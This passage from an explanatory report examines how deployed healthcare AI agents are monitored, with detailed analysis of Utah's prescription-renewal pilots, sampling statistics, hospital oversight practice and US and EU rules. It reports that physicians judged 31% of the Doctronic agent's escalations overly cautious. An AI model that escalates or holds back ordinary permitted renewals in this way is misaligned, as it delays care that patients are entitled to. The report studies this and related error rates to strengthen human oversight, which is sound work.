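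Support tickets gave some independent evidence of improvement, with tickets about interviews falling by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The study can't show that the reviews caused the improvement, because the firm reviewed the agent throughout and had no comparison group. Reviews also help only if someone acts on them. The firm got new results about every two weeks but released only three changes to the agent in five months.

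### What should restart close checking

An update that fixes some problems still needs close checking. With the April release, the interviewing agent's overall score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but its critical-failure rate also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. Some of those failures may have been faults in the recordings rather than the agent.

Other changes affect only some cases, so a site can concentrate its checks there:

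| What has changed | Which cases to check closely |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompt or instructions | A random sample of all cases, plus rare and dangerous ones |
| Record software, data feed or tool interface | Cases that use it, including apparently successful calls and empty results |
| Client group, department or type of task | Cases from the new group |
| Local policy or legal rule | Cases where the old and new rules give different answers |
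| Permission to take a new kind of action | Every such action, before it takes effect if it can't be undone |
| Reviewer, rubric or AI grader | Cases that the old and new reviewers both score |

Close checking should also restart after a CUSUM chart alarm or after two failed weeks in five, even if nobody knows of a change. It should also restart periodically when a vendor doesn't announce its updates, as with the AI scribes whose versions Fox and colleagues couldn't identify. A site could schedule a fresh sample of such an agent's work every month or so and adjust the interval once it knows how much the results vary.

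After an update, the old version's local record is still useful, but it should count for less, like the record of another site. The updated estimate in the previous section was 6.4%, with a range of 3.7% to 9.7%. If the site now counts the evidence behind that estimate as only 50 cases, the estimate stays the same but the range widens to roughly 1.5% to 14.5%. Nearly all of that range is above the break-even rate of 1.6%, which supports checking every case until new results narrow it.

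## Monitoring schedules in use and in law

Few organisations publish how closely they check an agent's work. Utah does, because it has waived parts of its licensing law for companies whose agents renew or write prescriptions, and each waiver includes a review schedule. The oldest of these pilots has also produced some results.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Around the start of 2026, the health technology company Doctronic launched an agent in Utah that renews existing prescriptions. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then recommends a renewal for 30,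 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common medicines but can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The parties signed the contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
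|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since lengthened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. Becker's had already reported a similar rule in January. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

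### What the agreement rates measure

Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. After five months in Utah, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the agent recommended and with 69% of its escalations. These figures measure different things, so the lower percentages in Utah don't show that the agent did worse in real use than in the company's test.

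The 500 cases were urgent-care consultations by video or phone, so the system had to assess a current complaint instead of deciding whether a long-term medicine was still suitable. The result also depended heavily on what counted as a match. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the cases. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

The 91% covers only the cases in which the agent recommended a renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Some of those renewals may have been safe. The 69% covers the cases that the agent passed to a physician. Physicians called the other 31% of escalations overly cautious, a mistake that mostly wastes time.

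The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests, on the assumption that physicians would have renewed the prescriptions when they thought the agent was too cautious.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would want more information or care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Agent escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
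| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The agent and the physicians agreed in about 85% of cases. Physicians would have held back 258 renewals, and the agent recommended 65 of these, or a quarter. That share matters more for safety than either of the published agreement rates, because these renewals would go straight to a pharmacy once physicians stopped reviewing them beforehand.

The state also published a higher figure: in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians thought the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, not the 91% that the first had approved, so this review could only raise the rate. The second physician overruled the first in about 6 of every 100 recommended renewals. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved cases, and had disagreed equally often in the other direction, both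 physicians would have approved only about 85% of the recommended renewals.

By the same estimate, two physicians would agree with each other on about 88% of the recommended renewals, close to their 91% agreement with the agent. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, which says that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with one another.

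All of these figures are uncertain. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. If the 91% came from 250 renewals, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between 87% and 94%. The state has started an independent evaluation. A Hungarian news report from October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, still quoted the May figures and described physicians as approving every renewal.

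The known disagreements between Doctronic and physicians seem to have been mild. Doctronic rated their risk from none to minor-to-moderate. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

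### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because without one a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

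The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in. The board voted unanimously in May to formally adopt its letter, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

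The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to the renewal of prescriptions without a physician's review at the time. The state's reply answers this objection only for phase 1. In phase 2, a patient may already have taken the medicine by the time a physician reads the case.

Even in phase 1, the physicians judge each renewal from the information the agent has gathered. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out in May that a patient may leave something out of their medical history, by accident or on purpose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that dispensing records show which medicines a patient collected but don't reliably show recent blood tests, blood pressure, new kidney disease, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

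If the agent and the physician both lack a test result that would have ruled out the medicine, both may approve it, and the case counts as agreement. Tests of the dental software described at the start had the same problem. To find such errors, the state would have to check a random sample of renewals against patients' full health records or track what happened to the patients afterwards.

The memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers, but argues that ordinary renewals are often based on equally little information. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed without the prescriber's approval, and doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills with little individual review. Requiring full records would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant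 to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

The office therefore recommended a compromise. Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, but patients could decline both. The office also proposed stricter checks for riskier medicines. For certain blood thinners, for example, the agent would ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

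### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one group of medicines and find no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate is probably below about 1.2%. This is useful evidence against common faults, such as misreading doses. But at 10,000 renewals a year, an error rate of 1.2% would still mean 120 errors.

The state can learn almost nothing about rare harms from the same 250 cases. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a serious injury, the chance of seeing such a case would be only 2.5% among 250 renewals and about 12% among the 1,250 in the original first two phases. The state has to rely on other protections against these harms, such as excluding dangerous drugs.

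Reviewing each group separately is a clear improvement on the original rule. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, phase 1 will include at least 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250. But some classes mix drugs with very different risks. "Inflammation/Pain" contains cetirizine, a common allergy tablet, and prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. If prednisone made up 5% of renewals in that class, 250 reviews would include about 12 prednisone renewals. Even if the agent got all 12 right, its error rate on prednisone could be as high as 22%.

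The switch from counting patients to counting prescriptions also weakens the evidence somewhat. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If such a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, all of their renewals could be wrong, so 250 prescriptions from 100 patients are less informative than 250 from 250 different patients.

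A clean record in Utah would be even weaker evidence about patients in another state. According to the memorandum, nobody knows how people who choose to use the agent differ from those who don't, and the mix of users could be different in other states. Local rules could also change the mix. Doctronic has held talks with officials in Arizona, where pharmacists can give emergency refills only during a declared emergency. Patients in Arizona might therefore use the agent in cases where they would have gone to a pharmacist in Utah. Utah's results alone also can't show how much the error rate varies between states.

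Monitoring detects problems much more slowly in phase 3. If the agent handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would give 50 reviews a month. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% would then take about five months, or about two and a half months with a 10% sample. A problem confined to one medicine could go unnoticed for much longer.

The published schedule also has no rule that returns the agent to closer review after a run of errors or an update, unlike the switching rules that factories use. The company may change the agent. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more renewals in light of the overly cautious cases, though the state has said it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution. Tuning could eliminate some of the 87 unnecessary escalations in the table, but it could also add to the 65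 renewals that physicians would have held back. The 250 reviews would then apply only to the earlier version of the agent.

The first phase is therefore a sensible way to catch common errors before they reach patients. The later phases would be easier to defend if the state set the monthly sample as a number of cases for each group of medicines, and returned a group to prior review whenever the agent changed or its results worsened.

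### Pass marks in other Utah pilots

The Doctronic agreement lists the measures on which the state will judge the agent, such as how often physicians agree with it, but sets no minimum scores. A later agreement with Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric medicines, sets minimums. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

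The first mark allows at most 4 disagreements and the second at most 9. The table shows how likely an agent is to pass each stage if its true rate of disagreement stays constant.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing first 250 | Chance of passing next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |

The second stage is much better at detecting a mediocre agent, but patients receive those 1,000 prescriptions before anyone reviews them. An agent with a 2% disagreement rate has a 44% chance of reaching that stage, where it would issue about 20 prescriptions that physicians would have queried.

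Doctronic's agent would miss the first mark with either its 91% or its 97%. The tasks differ, but most physicians would probably miss it too. If two physicians agree on only about 88% of renewals, an agent can exceed 98% only if its cases are unusually clear or its reviewers tend to accept what it proposes. A very high agreement rate could therefore indicate superficial review. A more informative check would have two physicians decide each case before seeing the agent's recommendation, then count the errors that both identify.

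Utah's newest schedules require fewer initial reviews where the likely harm is smaller. Nolla Health's agent diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards. The physician then checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Finding no errors in the first 100 cases would rule out only error rates above about 3%, but the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's.

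### A screening programme in India

An eye-screening programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu shows how a small sample of cases can be used to check an AI system over several years. The programme uses a Google system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The system is a prediction model, not an agent, but it is one of the few medical AI systems with published checks from long after launch. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues had eye specialists re-grade images from roughly 4,500 patients, about 1% of those screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The system detected about 97% of the severe cases and correctly cleared about 96% of the other patients.

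The programme was so large that a 1% sample was enough for a good estimate of the average, but the sample is much weaker evidence about any one site. An even split would give each site about 100 checked patients, including eight severe cases if 8% of them had severe disease. A site where the system caught all eight could still have a true miss rate of about 31%. To compare sites, the programme would need to check a minimum number of severe cases at each one, instead of the same percentage of patients everywhere.

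### What hospitals do

Hospitals have to spread their checks over many AI systems at once. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* gives two examples. Inova, a health system in Virginia, has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, so the total could double in about six months. Mount Sinai in New York uses AI in more than 100 ways. Its AI assurance lab, an independent team, tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and possible harm before launch and monitors them afterwards.

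In the earlier example, one round of local testing took 50 hours of expert time. At that rate, testing twelve new features a month would take 600 hours, or almost four full-time reviewers, not counting repeat tests of features already in use.

Inova used to track its AI systems in spreadsheets and relied partly on vendors' reports, which were hard to compare. It has since worked with the company Signal 1 on standard sets of measures for each type of AI. Inova's chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, estimates that these cover about 95% of what a typical application needs, and staff add the rest. Mount Sinai is testing Signal 1's platform on four very different tools. Its chief digital transformation officer, Robbie Freeman, expects the platform to shorten the work but not automate all of it. Neither hospital has published error rates from this monitoring, so it isn't clear how well the standard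 measures detect problems.

Many hospitals do less. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) used a 2023 national survey and found that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. The survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated their models, which requires much less than monitoring them continuously.

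Agent developers have rarely built in ways to detect changes in performance. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of health-care agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 98% had no working method for detecting and correcting drift, and roughly one study had at least part of one. Many of the agents were research prototypes, and the review counted a feature as missing if a paper mentioned it without a concrete procedure. The figure therefore doesn't show how many deployed agents lack monitoring, but a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent will include it.

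Hospitals can also pool their error reports. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network may reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once, but hospitals can't calculate an error rate from it.

### What the law requires

Utah's statute limits each pilot to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and requires the state to audit the companies while their agreements are in force. The individual agreements set the sampling rates, so the rates bind only the companies that signed them.

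It is unclear how federal law applies to these agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states regulate the practice of medicine. Becker's reported in January that the FDA had declined to comment on Doctronic and considered the matter outside its authority. But some experts think the agent falls under that authority, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

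For software that counts as a medical device, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of some higher-risk devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how to monitor performance after release, but such guidance isn't binding.

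The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems that decide who receives public benefits. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and must generally report serious incidents within 15 days. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. When providers choose data to train and test a system, they must also take account of the setting in which customers will use it. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to a rule about sites, but it covers the intended kind of setting, not each customer's workplace.

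The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so organisations need to check which date applies to their system.

Accreditation bodies have so far only given advice. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance recommending local testing before launch and monitoring in proportion to risk afterwards.

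None of these national or EU rules and guidelines sets a general sampling rate or requires a separate accuracy test at every site. An adopter that wants either must decide on it itself and, where it needs the vendor's cooperation, include it in the contract. The contract could require the vendor to announce every update, supply error counts from each existing site and give reviewers access to the agent's logs.
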